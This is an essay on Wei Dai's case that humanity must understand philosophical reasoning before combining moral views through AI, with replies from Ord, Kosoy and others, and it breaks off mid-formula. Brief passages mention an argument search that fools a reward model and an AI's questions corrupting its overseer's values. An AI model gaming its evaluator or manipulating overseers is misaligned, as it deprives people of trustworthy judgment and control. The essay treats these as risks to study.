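# Wei Dai's case for metaphilosophy before value aggregation, and the replies to it

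## Combining moral views, and the question Wei Dai puts first

People disagree about what matters morally, and many are also unsure of their own views. Any rule that combines the values of several people, or several moral theories, into one choice is a form of value aggregation. An election is a crude example, and voters can change their minds a few years later. Advanced AI might remove that chance to revise, because a society with machines far more capable than any human institution could fix its long-run course, including which beings count, who holds power, and what happens to the resources beyond Earth. Writers on the subject call a decision about values or power "lock-in" when nobody can undo it.

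Wei Dai thinks a society in that position should learn how people ought to form and judge moral views before it combines the ones its members hold now. Dai is a computer engineer who has written on LessWrong, an online forum about reasoning and AI, since its early days. His subject is metaphilosophy, the study of what philosophical reasoning is, how it works and what makes it go right or wrong. In his view, neither people nor AIs understand such reasoning well enough yet, so it is dangerous to settle the future by combining present moral views.

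### Two kinds of aggregation

"Combining moral views" can mean resolving one person's uncertainty or resolving a disagreement among many people. *Moral Uncertainty*, by William MacAskill, Krister Bykvist and Toby Ord (2020), addresses the first. It considers a person who has some credence, or degree of belief, in each of several moral theories. Where the theories score options on comparable scales, the book recommends choosing the option with the highest average score, with each theory weighted by the person's credence in it. Often this is impossible. A theory may rank murder as worse than lying without any measure of how much worse. A theory of rights forbids killing one person to save fifty, utilitarianism requires it, and the two share no unit for comparing what is at stake. For theories that only rank options, the book defends the Borda rule, a voting method in which an option earns points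 for every rival it beats in each ranking.

AI companies already combine conflicting human judgments when they train language models on human feedback. Annotators compare pairs of answers, and the company trains a "reward model" to predict their preferences, then trains the language model to score well on it. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) surveys work that treats this process as voting. The training method determines the voting rule, even if the developers didn't mean to choose one. With complete data and a reward model free to assign any score, the standard method ranks answers exactly by their Borda scores, where an answer's score is the chance that a random annotator prefers it to a randomly drawn alternative. This rule favors answers that nearly everyone finds acceptable over answers that divide people. Many developers first replace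 a split among annotators with the majority's verdict, which changes the voting rule to Copeland's, under which an answer's score is the number of head-to-head majority contests it wins.

So the two problems share their mathematics and some of its defects. For example, Borda results can change when near-copies of an option are added, a problem that appears in both literatures. But the weights mean different things. A theory's weight is the chooser's credence in it, which a good argument should change, even to zero if the theory turns out to be confused. A person's vote doesn't measure how likely that person is to be right, and most supporters of democracy would let people keep their votes even when they are wrong. The two kinds of weight are easy to confuse. A section of an AI safety textbook, also called *Moral Uncertainty*, suggests that AI systems simulate a parliament of "important moral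 views or stakeholders", without distinguishing between them.

### The moral parliament

The parliament began as a model for one person who is unsure which moral theory is right. The philosopher Nick Bostrom suggested it in 2006 and developed it with Ord, and *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty* (Newberry and Ord, 2021) set it out in full. Each theory gets delegates in an imaginary parliament in proportion to the person's credence in it, in the simplest case one delegate per percentage point. The delegates negotiate, and may trade a vote on one motion for a vote on another, introduce new options, or agree to back a compromise. Then each casts a single vote.

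Newberry and Ord tentatively favor "proportional chances voting", in which an option's chance of winning equals its share of the votes. A bloc of 60 delegates then has reason to bargain even with a bloc of 10, because any ballot might decide the outcome. A real lottery would occasionally pick an option that almost nobody wanted. Newberry and Ord avoid this by stipulating that the delegates bargain and vote in the belief that a lottery will follow, but the option with the most votes then wins, a deception that real legislators would notice.

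The report's test case is a woman named Kira who must order dinner. She has 40 percent credence in a view that counts only human welfare, 30 percent in one that also counts vertebrates, 10 percent in one that counts all animals, and 20 percent in a flat prohibition on pork. If she follows the theory she finds most likely, she eats pork pie. If she picks the dish most likely to be permissible, she eats linguine with clams, which has a 50 percent chance of being permissible. Her moral parliament would probably choose lentil curry, which few delegates want most and none strongly opposes.

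Kira's case lacks the numbers for an exact verdict, so here is another example. A donor must irrevocably commit a fortune. She has 50 percent credence that only human welfare matters, 30 percent that the welfare of all animals matters, and 20 percent that knowledge matters most. She can fund hospitals, animal sanctuaries, an observatory, or an institute that studies cheap plant protein. Each theory has its own scale from 0 to 10 for scoring the options.

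| Theory (seats) | Hospitals | Sanctuaries | Observatory | Protein institute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human welfare (50) | 10 | 0 | 2 | 6 |
| All animals' welfare (30) | 2 | 10 | 0 | 7 |
| Knowledge (20) | 0 | 0 | 10 | 5 |

If talks fail, each bloc votes for its favorite, and the delegates expect a lottery with chances of 50, 30 and 20 percent. That lottery is worth 0.5 × 10 + 0.3 × 0 + 0.2 × 2 = 5.4 to the human-welfare bloc, 4 to the animal-welfare bloc and 2 to the knowledge bloc. The institute is worth 6, 7 and 5 to them, respectively. Suppose the only possible deal is for every bloc to back the institute, and that delegates keep their word. All three blocs gain from the deal, so the institute gets every vote, although it was no bloc's first choice.

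If the donor's credence in the human-welfare theory rises by ten points, taken from the other two theories in proportion, the seats stand at 60, 24 and 16. The lottery is then worth 6.32 to the human-welfare bloc, more than the 6 it would get from the institute, so it refuses the deal and the hospitals win. The hospitals also win if the donor has the original credences but has never come across the theory about knowledge. Without that theory's twenty seats, the other two scale up to 62.5 and 37.5 percent, and the lottery is worth 6.25 to the human-welfare bloc. Cleverer bargains, in which blocs split their votes, would shift the point at which the outcome flips, but they would not supply the right weights or the missing theory.

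Newberry and Ord acknowledge that their approach, like its rivals, takes the options and the credences "as given". They also concede defects in the procedure itself. A parliament with three equal blocs can prefer A to B, B to C and C to A when it takes the choices separately. Bundling every choice of a lifetime into one sitting removes the cycle but makes the decision too complex for anyone to work out. A society that means to settle its whole future at once faces a decision more like that one than like Kira's dinner.

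The philosopher Peter Singer argues that people in rich countries must give much of their income to fight extreme poverty. *Moral Uncertainty* puts the cost of saving a child's life at about $3,200 and estimates, very roughly, that someone with at least 10 percent credence in Singer's conclusion ought to give, while someone with less than 1 percent may perhaps spend the money on herself. What a person ought to do therefore depends on her credence, and the book says that setting it "requires doing first-order moral philosophy". Dai's question is how anyone would know that they had done that philosophy well.

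### Idealizing people's wishes, or taking time to think

Some proposals do try to improve the inputs. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Eliezer Yudkowsky (2004) gives the example of Fred, who asks for box A because he thinks it contains a diamond. The diamond is in box B, so in Yudkowsky's sense Fred's volition is for B. Coherent extrapolated volition, or CEV, extends this idea to all of humanity and to moral questions: an AI should act on what humanity would want if it knew more and had thought longer, where those improved wishes agree. The strength and clarity of preferences count as well as the number of people who hold them, so a weak, muddled preference of 60 percent of humanity might lose to a strong, clear one of 10 percent. Yudkowsky later worries, though, that such weighting rules could make early mistakes hard to correct. He means CEV as an "initial dynamic", a starting procedure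 that humanity's extrapolated wishes could rewrite or abolish. This partly addresses Dai's concern, since the procedure includes moral growth. But programmers must still define the extrapolation. Yudkowsky writes that "the decision to hand decisions to humanity is still a decision," and he allows that different acceptable definitions might lead to different, equally stable end points.

In the long reflection, people would do the thinking themselves. Ord writes in *The Precipice* (2020), as quoted in the essay *For A Deep Reflection*, that once humanity has secured its survival, it can take its time "to reflect upon what we truly desire". MacAskill had already used the name in interviews in 2018, when he imagined perhaps ten billion people debating for ten thousand years before anyone settled the stars. He thought it reckless to tell capable AIs to work out what is right and then do it, and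 preferred that they supply arguments while humans made the judgments. He did not expect reflection to replace aggregation altogether, since some disagreements might remain and require compromise. The best-known objection, reported in the EA Forum's *Long reflection*, is that nearly eliminating existential risk would itself require large, irreversible decisions about global governance, space settlement and cognitive enhancement, the very decisions the reflection was supposed to inform.

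### Asking the public

Democratic approaches to choosing an AI's values use the views people already hold. The usual argument for them rests more on the right of people who live with an AI's behavior to have a say in it than on the accuracy of their views. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) describes an exercise in which about 1,000 people in 19 countries ranked four possible answers to each of a series of contentious prompts. A reasoning model ranked the same answers according to the Model Spec, the company's framework for how its models should behave. The people and the model agreed about 80 percent of the time, and their disagreements clustered around political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. OpenAI adopted some of the changes the disagreements suggested, deferred others and rejected the rest.

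The 80 percent figure is weaker evidence than it looks, because earlier training on human preferences probably influenced how the ranking model read the Spec. OpenAI also lists as a limitation that participants judged each case by itself, without weighing one principle against another, which bears directly on Dai's concern. The company thinks future rounds need more context and more time for deliberation. OpenAI wrote in March 2026 that it was still investing in this kind of feedback.

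Other projects give deliberation a larger place. The Collective Intelligence Project's *Democracy and AI* (2025) recounts six dialogues with over 10,000 participants in more than 70 countries. The organization designed them to draw out people's judgments after they had faced tradeoffs and disagreement. But 47 percent of participants said that talking with AI chatbots made them feel more certain of their beliefs. If so, AI systems are already shaping the views that such a process would feed back into AI systems, which complicates these efforts. In *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (2026), Hélène Landemore and Audrey Tang call for a global citizens' assembly, though its subject would be how fast AI development should go, not which values to build in.

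OpenAI can amend its Spec next year, so none of this is lock-in, and a mistake in the Spec does little harm. Dai's worry applies fully only when the same methods, or the same unexamined opinions, are used to settle something permanently.

### How Dai came to the question

Dai came to metaphilosophy through science, probability theory and decision theory rather than through ethics, as he recounts in *Meta Questions about Metaphilosophy* (2023). He became interested in science at about 10 and in the philosophy of science at 15. At 20 he thought that probability theory had more or less solved the philosophy of science, until he ran into puzzles about copying, forgetting and how an observer should reason about its own place in the world. He asked where probability theory came from and, following the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern, concluded that it came from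 decision theory, the study of rational choice. Decision theory occupied him from about 25, but he could not solve it either. As far as he could see, it came from philosophers trying to do philosophy, and by 35 he was asking what that activity was and whether AIs would be any good at it.

Each step seemed obvious to Wei Dai, but he estimates that 90 to 99 percent of the people who had come that far did not take it. By age 45 he was not making much progress alone, and he wondered why almost nobody else worked on the problem. He had listened to every recent podcast on AI risk he could find, and had heard nobody raise it.

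In his early post *Metaphilosophical Mysteries* (2010), Wei Dai wrote that building a safe and beneficial AI seemed to require people, within decades, either to solve most of the open problems in philosophy or to understand philosophy well enough to program an AI to solve them. He was not optimistic about either, but thought the second slightly easier, or at least less explored. He then asked why humans can do philosophy at all, since foragers and farmers had no evident use for it and evolution does not plan ahead. Yet people went from having no concept of probability to a mathematical theory of rational belief, and then began to find faults in that theory.

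Dai contrasts this with an idealized machine that always maximizes expected utility. It starts from a "universal prior", a fixed rule for assigning initial probabilities to every hypothesis that a computer program can express, and updates on evidence. Such a machine could be extremely intelligent, but if its prior were wrong, it could never detect the error. A moral parliament has much the same limitation, because its delegates can bargain skillfully over the options but have no way to discover that the parliament includes the wrong theories.

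He offers three possible explanations for the human ability to do philosophy. Nearly all minds may have it, with the utility maximizer a rare exception. Evolution may have produced it as a side effect of selecting for something else. Or it may be rare, and humans were lucky. Dai did not know how to tell which was right. The answer matters for building AI because a capable AI will probably have the ability if nearly all minds do, but this can't be assumed if humans got it by luck. The maximizer is a thought experiment, so it shows that an intelligent mind can lack philosophical ability but not how common such minds are.

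An error in the universal prior seems to Dai to be an objective mistake, whether or not a given mind can see it. In ethics, he writes in the post, objective truth either does not exist or is much harder to find. If moral questions have answers, combining people's views resembles pooling estimates, and the result is only as good as the reasoning behind them. If they have none, combining views is closer to a settlement among parties, and someone would have to explain what it means to reason better about values.

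## Wei Dai's argument that philosophy must come first

In *Some Thoughts on Metaphilosophy* (2019), Dai tries to describe what better reasoning would involve. He opens by warning that a powerful AI, or a civilization of humans and AIs, would probably cause astronomical waste if it acted on wrong philosophical ideas. He calls solving metaphilosophy "one way" to avoid this, which allows for other ways.

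### A slow method for unfamiliar problems

Dai's working definition of philosophy is what people do when a question confuses them or when they have no established method for answering it. He connects this to distributional shift, a problem in machine learning where systems trained on one kind of data tend to fail on another. In Dai's view, a system in this situation extrapolates more or less at random. People sometimes notice that a case is unfamiliar and feel confused instead of extrapolating anyway. Ordinary moral training doesn't prepare anyone to say, for example, whether insects or learning algorithms deserve moral concern. Philosophical reasoning gives people a chance of extending their values to such cases in a principled way.

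A commenter replied that probability theory already accounts for the confusion. Someone who has seen a coin land heads 1,000 times and then sees tails becomes less sure of the coin, and has reason to explore before betting again. That may explain how people notice a strange case, but it doesn't explain how they should reason about it afterwards.

Dai thinks philosophy might work on any problem, but that it is very slow. A person can spend a whole life on one philosophical question without becoming very confident in an answer, and humanity has worked on some of them for thousands of years. He therefore thinks the best use of philosophy is to find faster methods. People once tried to settle questions about nature by philosophical argument, and later used philosophy to work out how science should proceed. They did something similar with logic for mathematics and decision theory for choices.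 Metaphilosophy would apply the same strategy to philosophy itself.

Dai borrows a model from the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber to show why philosophy is hard to rely on in the meantime. A Turing machine is the standard mathematical model of a computer, and an ordinary one writes its answer and halts. Schmidhuber's "General Turing machine" can change its answer and need never halt. It solves a problem if it changes its answer only finitely many times and its final answer is correct.

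Suppose such a machine is working on whether the suffering of insects matters morally. Its output reads yes, then no, then yes. If the second yes is correct and never changes, the machine has already solved the problem. But nobody reading the output can know that, because the first yes looked the same.

Waiting longer doesn't always help. For example, a machine can try to determine whether a program will ever finish running by writing "no", starting the program, and changing its answer to "yes" if the program finishes. Its final answer is right for every program, which no ordinary Turing machine can achieve, and it changes its answer at most once. But an observer who sees "no" can't tell whether that answer is final.

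As an example, one commenter on the post said that philosophers took knowledge to be justified true belief for some 2,300 years, until Edmund Gettier produced counterexamples.

On this picture, using a vote or a moral parliament to fix the future is like reading the machine's output on one day and then switching it off. Pooling many people's outputs doesn't solve this if they are all still changing. The comparison has limits, because such a machine can also alternate between yes and no forever or settle on a wrong answer, and Dai does not show that human philosophy converges on anything. But his warning about lock-in depends only on the weaker claim that people might still change their present answers for good reasons.

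### Why a learned copy might fail

If a machine like this were the only way to solve some vital problems, Dai writes, its owners would want to reverse-engineer it and make copies. If they couldn't, they would want to surround it with layers of protection. For human philosophy, protection might mean halting technological progress through global coordination, or building AIs that take their goals from simulated humans living in a safe virtual environment.

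One possible shortcut is to train a machine learning model on the philosophy that people have produced and let it continue the work. Dai objects that the human process has internal states that do not appear in its written output, and that without understanding that process, nobody could check that the model would converge on the same answers.

He makes this more concrete by dividing philosophical reasoning into three parts:

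- A. People propose new ideas, arguments and counterarguments.
- B. They evaluate the ones they have.
- C. What they have read and argued changes some hidden state in them, which alters how they propose and evaluate from then on.

Someone who reads Gettier, for instance, might become suspicious of neat definitions in general and start looking for counterexamples elsewhere. In their next paper, they present an argument but may not mention this change of habit.

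Evaluation looks like the easiest part to learn. Developers could train a model to score arguments and then search for the arguments with the highest scores. Dai grants that this might work out well, but he sees no reason to be confident that discarding the other two parts would be safe, especially in the long run. He thinks machine learning would struggle to capture how people propose ideas, because there is too little training data, and how their hidden state changes, because nobody can observe it. He also briefly mentions the risk that a search for high scores tends to find arguments that fool the model.

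Dai's worry about proposing ideas is the most dated. He wrote in early 2019, and language models now produce philosophical arguments in any quantity. In later comments on the EA Forum, Dai accepts that AIs can help here but sees a different difficulty. He pictures a philosophical debate as a tree of arguments and successive replies. The tree grows exponentially, and nobody knows how much of it must be explored to solve a problem. If every argument drew three replies, the tenth round alone would contain 59,049 of them. AIs may lack good judgment about which branches to follow, or may produce more than any human could read in time. People would then be strongly tempted to let the AIs draw the conclusions. If they drew their own, they could still get them wrong, since philosophers who have read the same literature already disagree.

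Dai concludes that it would be "enormously risky" to go through the transition to advanced AI without either solving metaphilosophy or building AIs that reach correct philosophical conclusions by themselves. This is stronger than the 2019 wording. He has since grown less sure of the second option. *A Conflict Between AI Alignment and Philosophical Competence* explains that, apart from a durable pause in AI development, his main hope had been for AIs that are both aligned with humans and good at philosophy. Alignment research seems to require a correct understanding of what values are. Philosophers have not settled that question, so uncertainty seems to be the right attitude for now. The argument lowered his hope of getting both qualities in one system, but he did not yet know by how much.

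### What would count as a solution

When a commenter asked how anyone would know that they had solved metaphilosophy, Dai replied that people should understand what they are doing in philosophy at least as well as they now understand what they are doing in mathematics or science. Mathematicians have many open problems, but they know that a valid proof would settle one. Similarly, with a solution to metaphilosophy, people would know what a good answer to an ethical question looks like and how to work toward one, though the solution would not by itself answer the question.

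Solving metaphilosophy can't mean finding a checklist that settles every philosophical dispute in a few steps, if Dai is right that no fixed number of rounds of debate may be enough. In another commenter's more modest picture of success, philosophers make technical progress on many separate problems, notice that a few general techniques keep producing the solutions, and find reasons to expect those techniques to work on new problems. On that account, much ordinary philosophy has to come before metaphilosophy. Dai thought their positions were close, but he gave more weight to the chance of understanding a class of problems before understanding any single problem in it. For example, a programmer can give an AI a good decision theory without understanding every decision the AI will face.

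The commenter who asked about the standard proposed a practical alternative in which researchers would build a series of improving models of philosophical reasoning. They would test the models against one another and against human reasoning the models had not seen. If the models kept agreeing as they improved, people could pick an action that was acceptable under most of the models. Agreement meant only that an answer was tolerable, and not disastrous, by the other models' standards. The commenter was optimistic that this would work fairly early on, but admitted that the optimism was "not well justified and possibly motivated".

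Dai replied that the plan might work, but that researchers could easily miss an error they did not know to test for. The models might fail on entire classes of philosophical problems that nobody has yet recognized. Models that had passed every test a philosopher could devise in 1850 might agree with one another perfectly and still have nothing sensible to contribute on whether an exact copy of a person is the same person, or on how to compare populations of different sizes. Agreement among models is also weak evidence if they all learned from the same writings. Dai judged the plan much riskier than gaining real understanding, or than putting excellent philosophers and AI researchers in a safe, productive setting with no time pressure. He thought the details of such a setting would take work but did not look hugely difficult.

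### Five routes to a good outcome

That same month, Dai asked in *The Argument from Philosophical Difficulty* (2019) how AI could turn out well if a good long-term future depends on hard philosophical questions. He had originally thought of three routes, and others had since suggested two more, which made him slightly more optimistic. He describes the obstacles mostly in general terms in the post, but ties them to particular routes in his replies and other writing.

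The most direct approach is to solve all the important philosophical problems in advance and program the answers into the AI. The slow progress of philosophy is a strong reason against this approach.

Another approach is to solve metaphilosophy and program the solution into an AI, which can then do the rest. Dai did not expect anyone to manage this before human-level AI arrives. He called it a small chance of a high return, and thought somebody should try partly because failure would be evidence that the problem is hard. He didn't know how else to persuade people to accept sacrifices such as stopping technological progress, and he doubted that even this evidence would persuade many. He also didn't expect AIs to solve the problem later, because metaphilosophy is itself a philosophical problem. If people have made little progress on it by then, he argued, their AIs probably won't be much help.

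An AI could instead learn philosophical reasoning from humans, or consult simulated ones. The difficulties here are the hidden states and the lack of any check on the copy. Dai was interested in a hybrid design that would use idealized humans to undo damage to people's values, but he suspected that building it would also raise hard philosophical problems.

The fourth possibility is a long reflection that starts after humanity has AI but before it settles space, with technological progress stopped for thousands or millions of years. Dai thought it fairly likely that at least a hundred years would be necessary. Everyone would have to cooperate throughout, despite strong competitive pressure to move ahead.

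The last route relies on corrigible AI, meaning AI that accepts correction and defers to the people who oversee it. Some users would care about getting philosophy right, and their AIs would protect them and secure their share of the universe's resources until they had done so. The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah was most hopeful about this route, and Dai spent much of the discussion arguing against it. Dai's main concern was value corruption, a change in someone's values, through manipulation or accident, that the person would reject on competent reflection. If companies compete to please their users, the route depends on those users being cautious and caring about philosophy. If the AIs answer to the companies instead, a few people gain tremendous power, which can corrupt them too. A careful AI might stop and ask its overseer whenever it is unsure, but Dai pointed out that its questions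 could also change the overseer's values.

Dai concluded that it "seems hard to end up in any of these scenarios" without something going wrong along the way. He gave no probabilities, but a hypothetical example illustrates the argument. If a route needs five things to go right, each with an independent 80 percent chance, it succeeds only about 33 percent of the time, even though each step is likely to succeed.

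The argument is open to challenge because, if humanity could try all five routes and their failures were unrelated, a 33 percent chance for each would give about an 86 percent chance that at least one succeeds. Dai's pessimism is reasonable only if the routes tend to fail together. He has some grounds for thinking they do, since human weaknesses, competition and poor coordination threaten several of them at once.

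The commenter Shmi objected that lists of the only possible ways to do something usually reflect a lack of imagination. Dai answered that he had listed the ways he and others had come up with, and had never claimed the list was complete. He asked whether repeated failure to find an easy approach was at least useful evidence that a problem is hard, and Shmi agreed that it was. Another commenter, William_S, wondered whether a pretty good future might require much less philosophy than the best possible one. Dai conceded "a significant chance that we could just get lucky" and admitted that his arguments against relying on corrigible AI were not watertight. But he argued that people who want to reduce existential risk should not count on luck.

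### The Long Self-Correction

By 2026 Dai was putting more weight on the defects of the people who would do the philosophy. Dai (2026), in *The Long (Self-)Correction*, proposes a long process of repairing human flaws before anyone builds superintelligent AI. The post, from July of that year, lists eight of them:

1. People have no workable moral framework. Theories based on consequences, on duties and on virtues all have serious problems.
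2. People are bad at philosophy and at long-term strategy.
3. They don't realize how bad they are at either.
4. In practice, human morality is a kind of status game that in most places discourages careful strategy and philosophy.
5. Desires for power and status, which one person can often satisfy only at another's expense, drive much of human behavior, but plans for the long-term future almost never discuss them.
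6. People are easy to manipulate, and can also lead themselves astray, through flattery, infatuation, hero worship, spirituality or plausible philosophical arguments.
7. They do not understand the nature of philosophy, so they don't know even in principle how to fix many of the other flaws.
8. They underestimate how flawed they are and how the problems interlock, so they put too much faith in partial solutions.

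Dai chose flaws he thinks would be hard to fix even with help from AI or more intelligent humans, and deliberately left out widespread ignorance and the difficulty of large-scale coordination. As evidence of overconfidence, he cites the early years of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety organization, and FTX, the cryptocurrency exchange whose founder hoped to fund good causes. FTX is a poor example, since its collapse involved fraud as well as misjudgment. His examples of seductive philosophy are stronger: Objectivism, Ayn Rand's philosophy of rational self-interest, and dialectical materialism, the official philosophy of the Soviet Union. The partial solutions he has in mind include making AIs corrigible and making sure the right people win the AI race.

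Metaphilosophy is now one of eight items on the list, but it has a special place because, without knowing what philosophy is, people are unsure how to fix many of the others.

Dai objects that the phrase "AI pause" doesn't specify how long the pause should last or what it is for. People would presumably use the time to make AI safer, but he thinks the deeper problem is that humans themselves "aren't safe", meaning they can't be trusted to build powerful AIs, to oversee them, or to supply the values the AIs should follow. A commenter replied that a pause deliberately leaves the longer-term solution open, since people disagree about what it should be and all of them need time. Dai thought that made sense, and explained that he had wanted a name for a different idea, not a replacement for "AI pause" everywhere.

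Dai thinks the term "long reflection" suggests that people mainly lack time to think. But extra time could make things worse for someone who is overconfident and easily persuaded, and a movement could spend a thousand years elaborating a mistaken doctrine. Dai also doesn't accept that things would turn out fine if aligned AIs sincerely helped people think, or did the thinking for them.

Dai draws hope from the progress that humans have "seemingly, mysteriously" made on these flaws over a very long period. If people preserve the conditions that allowed this progress, and give nobody the power to derail it permanently, he thinks it may build on itself until humanity can justify reshaping the universe, though he says the process may fail. But he cannot explain the progress, just as in 2010 he could not explain why humans can do philosophy at all, so it is hard to know which conditions to preserve.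 The people who judge that morality has improved also hold values shaped by the same history.

### Toby Ord's reply

Ord replied under the post that he agreed with Dai so much that he did not see their proposals as alternatives. He thought the Long Self-Correction described how people would have to change during a long reflection. Dai's account of slow, mysterious progress was close to Ord's own view that philosophy, politics, civil society and religion have together improved morality over thousands of years. Ord would also include scientific work on what humanity can achieve and which tradeoffs it faces.

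This surprised Dai, who remembered *The Precipice* as much more optimistic. Ord said that his views had sharpened and changed in emphasis, and that he had not explicitly thought about many of the flaws when he wrote it. He was still not fully convinced, and in particular was unsure how to make "humans are bad at philosophy" into a meaningful statement. This is difficult because humans are the only known philosophers and there is no agreed standard to measure them against.

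Dai then asked whether the long reflection was supposed to come before or after superintelligence. Ord answered that he had meant it to come before, and thought MacAskill had too. He argued that humanity does not have to risk building superintelligence to think well, because it could develop narrower and safer tools, such as theorem provers. He would not ban every new technology in the meantime, only delay radical steps such as superintelligence or spreading through the galaxy until people understood the risks. He thought the process should ideally last thousands of years, and had calculated that humanity could take up to millions of years without losing an appreciable fraction of its future. Dai also wants the Long Self-Correction to come before superintelligence, which is a stricter position than the pause "some time after AI" that he described in 2019.

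Ord and Dai differ over when humanity can be secure from permanent catastrophe. Ord's book puts that security before the long reflection, while Dai thinks humanity can reach it only once the self-correction is largely finished. Even if people had dealt with every other danger, their own flaws could lead the process to a wrong outcome they could not reverse, or collective overconfidence could lead them to end it too soon. Either mistake could permanently destroy humanity's potential, which would make it an existential catastrophe by Ord's own definition.

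Ord agreed that Dai could well be right about such traps but still thought his own ordering was roughly correct. He thought people should deal with present dangers and build good defenses against new ones before they turn to reflection. He expected the traps to develop slowly enough for people to learn about them and avoid them. He also worried less about a bad start because he would not give the reflection a formal structure, and philosophy had none during the past three thousand years. He conceded that removing every trap first and reflecting second is a simplification. His ordering depends heavily on whether people can recognize a slow trap while they are in it, and the third and sixth flaws on Dai's list are reasons to doubt that they can.

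## Aggregating values now, and Dai's objections

Ord and Dai both want humanity to spend a very long time improving its judgment, which would require nearly everyone to hold back until it had finished. People who would aggregate values now ask for less, because they need agreement only on a procedure, not on whether morality has true answers, and the procedure can work with people as they are now. Aggregation also gives rivals a reason not to fight, since a group that expects a tolerable share of the future whoever builds the most powerful AI has less to gain by racing to build it first. Some defenders of CEV add that people who agree on little else could naturally settle on giving every person an equal say. Critics reply that AI company staff and heads of state would get far more than an equal share in any real bargain.

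### Doubt as a reason for a parliament

In *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment* (2024), the philosophers Michael Dale and Bradford Saad arrive at aggregation from doubts as deep as Dai's. They start from the claim that natural selection shaped human values. Selection favored values that led to reproduction, whether or not they were correct, so perhaps people have no good reason to trust their values. Dale and Saad compare this to someone who believes baobab trees are native to Australia, then learns that she took a pill designed to produce that belief. The belief could still be true by coincidence, but she no longer has grounds for holding it.

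Some of these "debunking" arguments attack only certain values, such as selfishness, retribution or a preference for one's own species, while others attack all of morality. Philosophers disagree sharply about whether any of them succeed, but someone who thinks one might be sound should already be less confident in the values it attacks. An AI might also change its own values after encountering such an argument, and Dale and Saad cite Dai's 2010 post as a precedent for treating philosophical problems as a source of misalignment.

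They favor a parliamentary approach, which is attractive for anyone in this position. For example, if the donor choosing between hospitals, sanctuaries, an observatory and a protein institute reads a fairly good argument against favoring humans, she can move some seats away from the human-welfare bloc without declaring the argument sound.

She still has to decide how many seats to move, though, and Dai doubts people can make that kind of judgment well. An argument against all moral values is a bigger problem. Dale and Saad point out that it would also undercut any judgment about which criterion an AI should use to find better values. Presumably that includes the judgment that a parliament is a good idea.

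### Morality as a status game

Dai's main objection to relying on people's present values comes from a 2021 post. He thought many alignment researchers imagine that people suspect they are confused about morality and want to reason their way to something better. In his view, this describes few people besides moral philosophers and the researchers themselves. To describe everyone else, he quotes Will Storr's book *The Status Game*, in which people display virtue to earn standing in their group and experience the group's rules as plain facts. One of Storr's examples is Marie Stopes, a birth control campaigner, antisemite and eugenicist whom readers of *The Guardian* voted Woman of the Millennium.

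Storr's evidence is uneven. He reports that only 31 of 11,672 American organ donations in one study were anonymous, but someone who gives a kidney to a sibling usually can't do so anonymously. Dai relies on the book mostly because it matches how he sees history and the people around him.

A commenter suggested that people who keep their autonomy and can consult an aligned AI could improve their values over time. Dai asked what would happen if people asked the AI to make them more moral, and by "more moral" partly meant having fewer doubts about their current beliefs. For example, a man whose neighbors admire firmness might want help to stop sympathizing with outsiders. An AI that helped him would be working as intended, and any later vote or bargain would include his hardened view.

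This is why Dai wrote that part of him is more afraid of many futures in which "alignment is solved" than of a future in which a paperclip maximizer, the stock example of an AI with a worthless goal, wipes out all life. He later explained that he meant his selfish side and the side that leans toward negative utilitarianism, which prioritizes reducing suffering.

The alignment researcher Vanessa Kosoy replied that nearly everyone's morality works this way, and that philosophers and effective altruists belong to a tribe that awards status for different things. Dai agreed, and this worried him too, because nobody knows what will happen to the philosophers' status game once all the players have AI advisers. This complicates his own plan, since the same people would be working on metaphilosophy.

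Kosoy thinks people have "true intrinsic values", which are the values that make a person's behavior look most like a rational agent's. She thinks these are largely genetic and fixed, and that moral reasoning mostly determines which values people pretend to have. Dai had not come across this theory and asked for a fuller account. Kosoy had not written one but pointed to related work on signaling.

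Much of their disagreement is about whether people partly form their values by thinking and arguing. If Kosoy is right that they don't, an AI could start aggregating as soon as it could read people's real values, and their moral posturing would matter little. If they do, an AI that read their values today would record them while they were still forming. Neither offered evidence that would settle the question. Kosoy added that if reflection does form values, an AI that disrupts it would harm even a single user, so researchers should tackle the problem in that simpler case first. Dai found that reasonable.

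### Private utopias

Kosoy proposed a lower bound on how well aggregation could go, in which an AI would build a private utopia for each person, as isolated from the others as that person wanted. Groups could also share one. Dai doubted that isolation would suit people who spend so much of their lives competing for status. He also asked what would stop them from simulating their enemies to punish them, or creating low-status people to dominate.

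Kosoy answered that a utopia could contain any number of people created by the AI, but nobody could simulate an existing person without that person's consent. She admitted that someone could still create people to dominate, and that this would be bad. She still far preferred that outcome to a universe of paperclips, and hoped for something better than her lower bound.

Dai then asked why an aggregation rule would include the consent requirement. If a large bloc wanted to simulate one particular person to punish him, and only he and a few others objected, the rule might protect everybody except him.

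Kosoy proposed aggregating values through cooperative bargaining. Models of such bargaining have a disagreement point, which is the outcome if the parties reach no agreement. She set it at everyone dying, which she expects if nobody builds an aligned AI, so no party has to accept anything worse than death. She considered two standard rules for choosing among the remaining outcomes. The Nash solution maximizes the product of everyone's gains over the disagreement point, (u₁ − d₁) × … × (uₙ − dₙ), where uᵢ is what an outcome is worth to person i and dᵢ is what disagreement is worth to them. The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution gives each person the same fraction of the largest gain that person could have hoped for, and makes the fraction as large as possible.

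Kosoy conceded that Nash bargaining could treat infamous people badly. If a million people each gain 0.01 percent more from seeing someone punished, the product of their gains grows by a factor of 1.0001 to the millionth power, or about 10⁴³. The rule would then approve the punishment even if it cut the victim's gain over death to a trillionth of what it was.

Kalai-Smorodinsky bargaining protects him better, because it doesn't let one person's fraction fall far below everyone else's to please a larger group. But Kosoy thought it might work poorly if people differed greatly in what they could hope for. If a few people had extreme demands, there might also be no outcome that everyone preferred to death, so the AI might have to exclude outliers. Another commenter thought this almost certain and saw no principled way to choose whom to exclude.

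### Bargaining in two stages

Kosoy then found a repair aimed at "nosy" preferences, meaning preferences about how other people live. Write xᵢ for the experiences of person i over a lifetime, and y for any facts that matter to people but that nobody can observe directly. The procedure first replaces each person's utility uᵢ with a new one:

Dᵢuᵢ(xᵢ, y) = the maximum of uᵢ(x₁, …, xₙ, y) over everyone else's experiences, holding xᵢ and y fixed.

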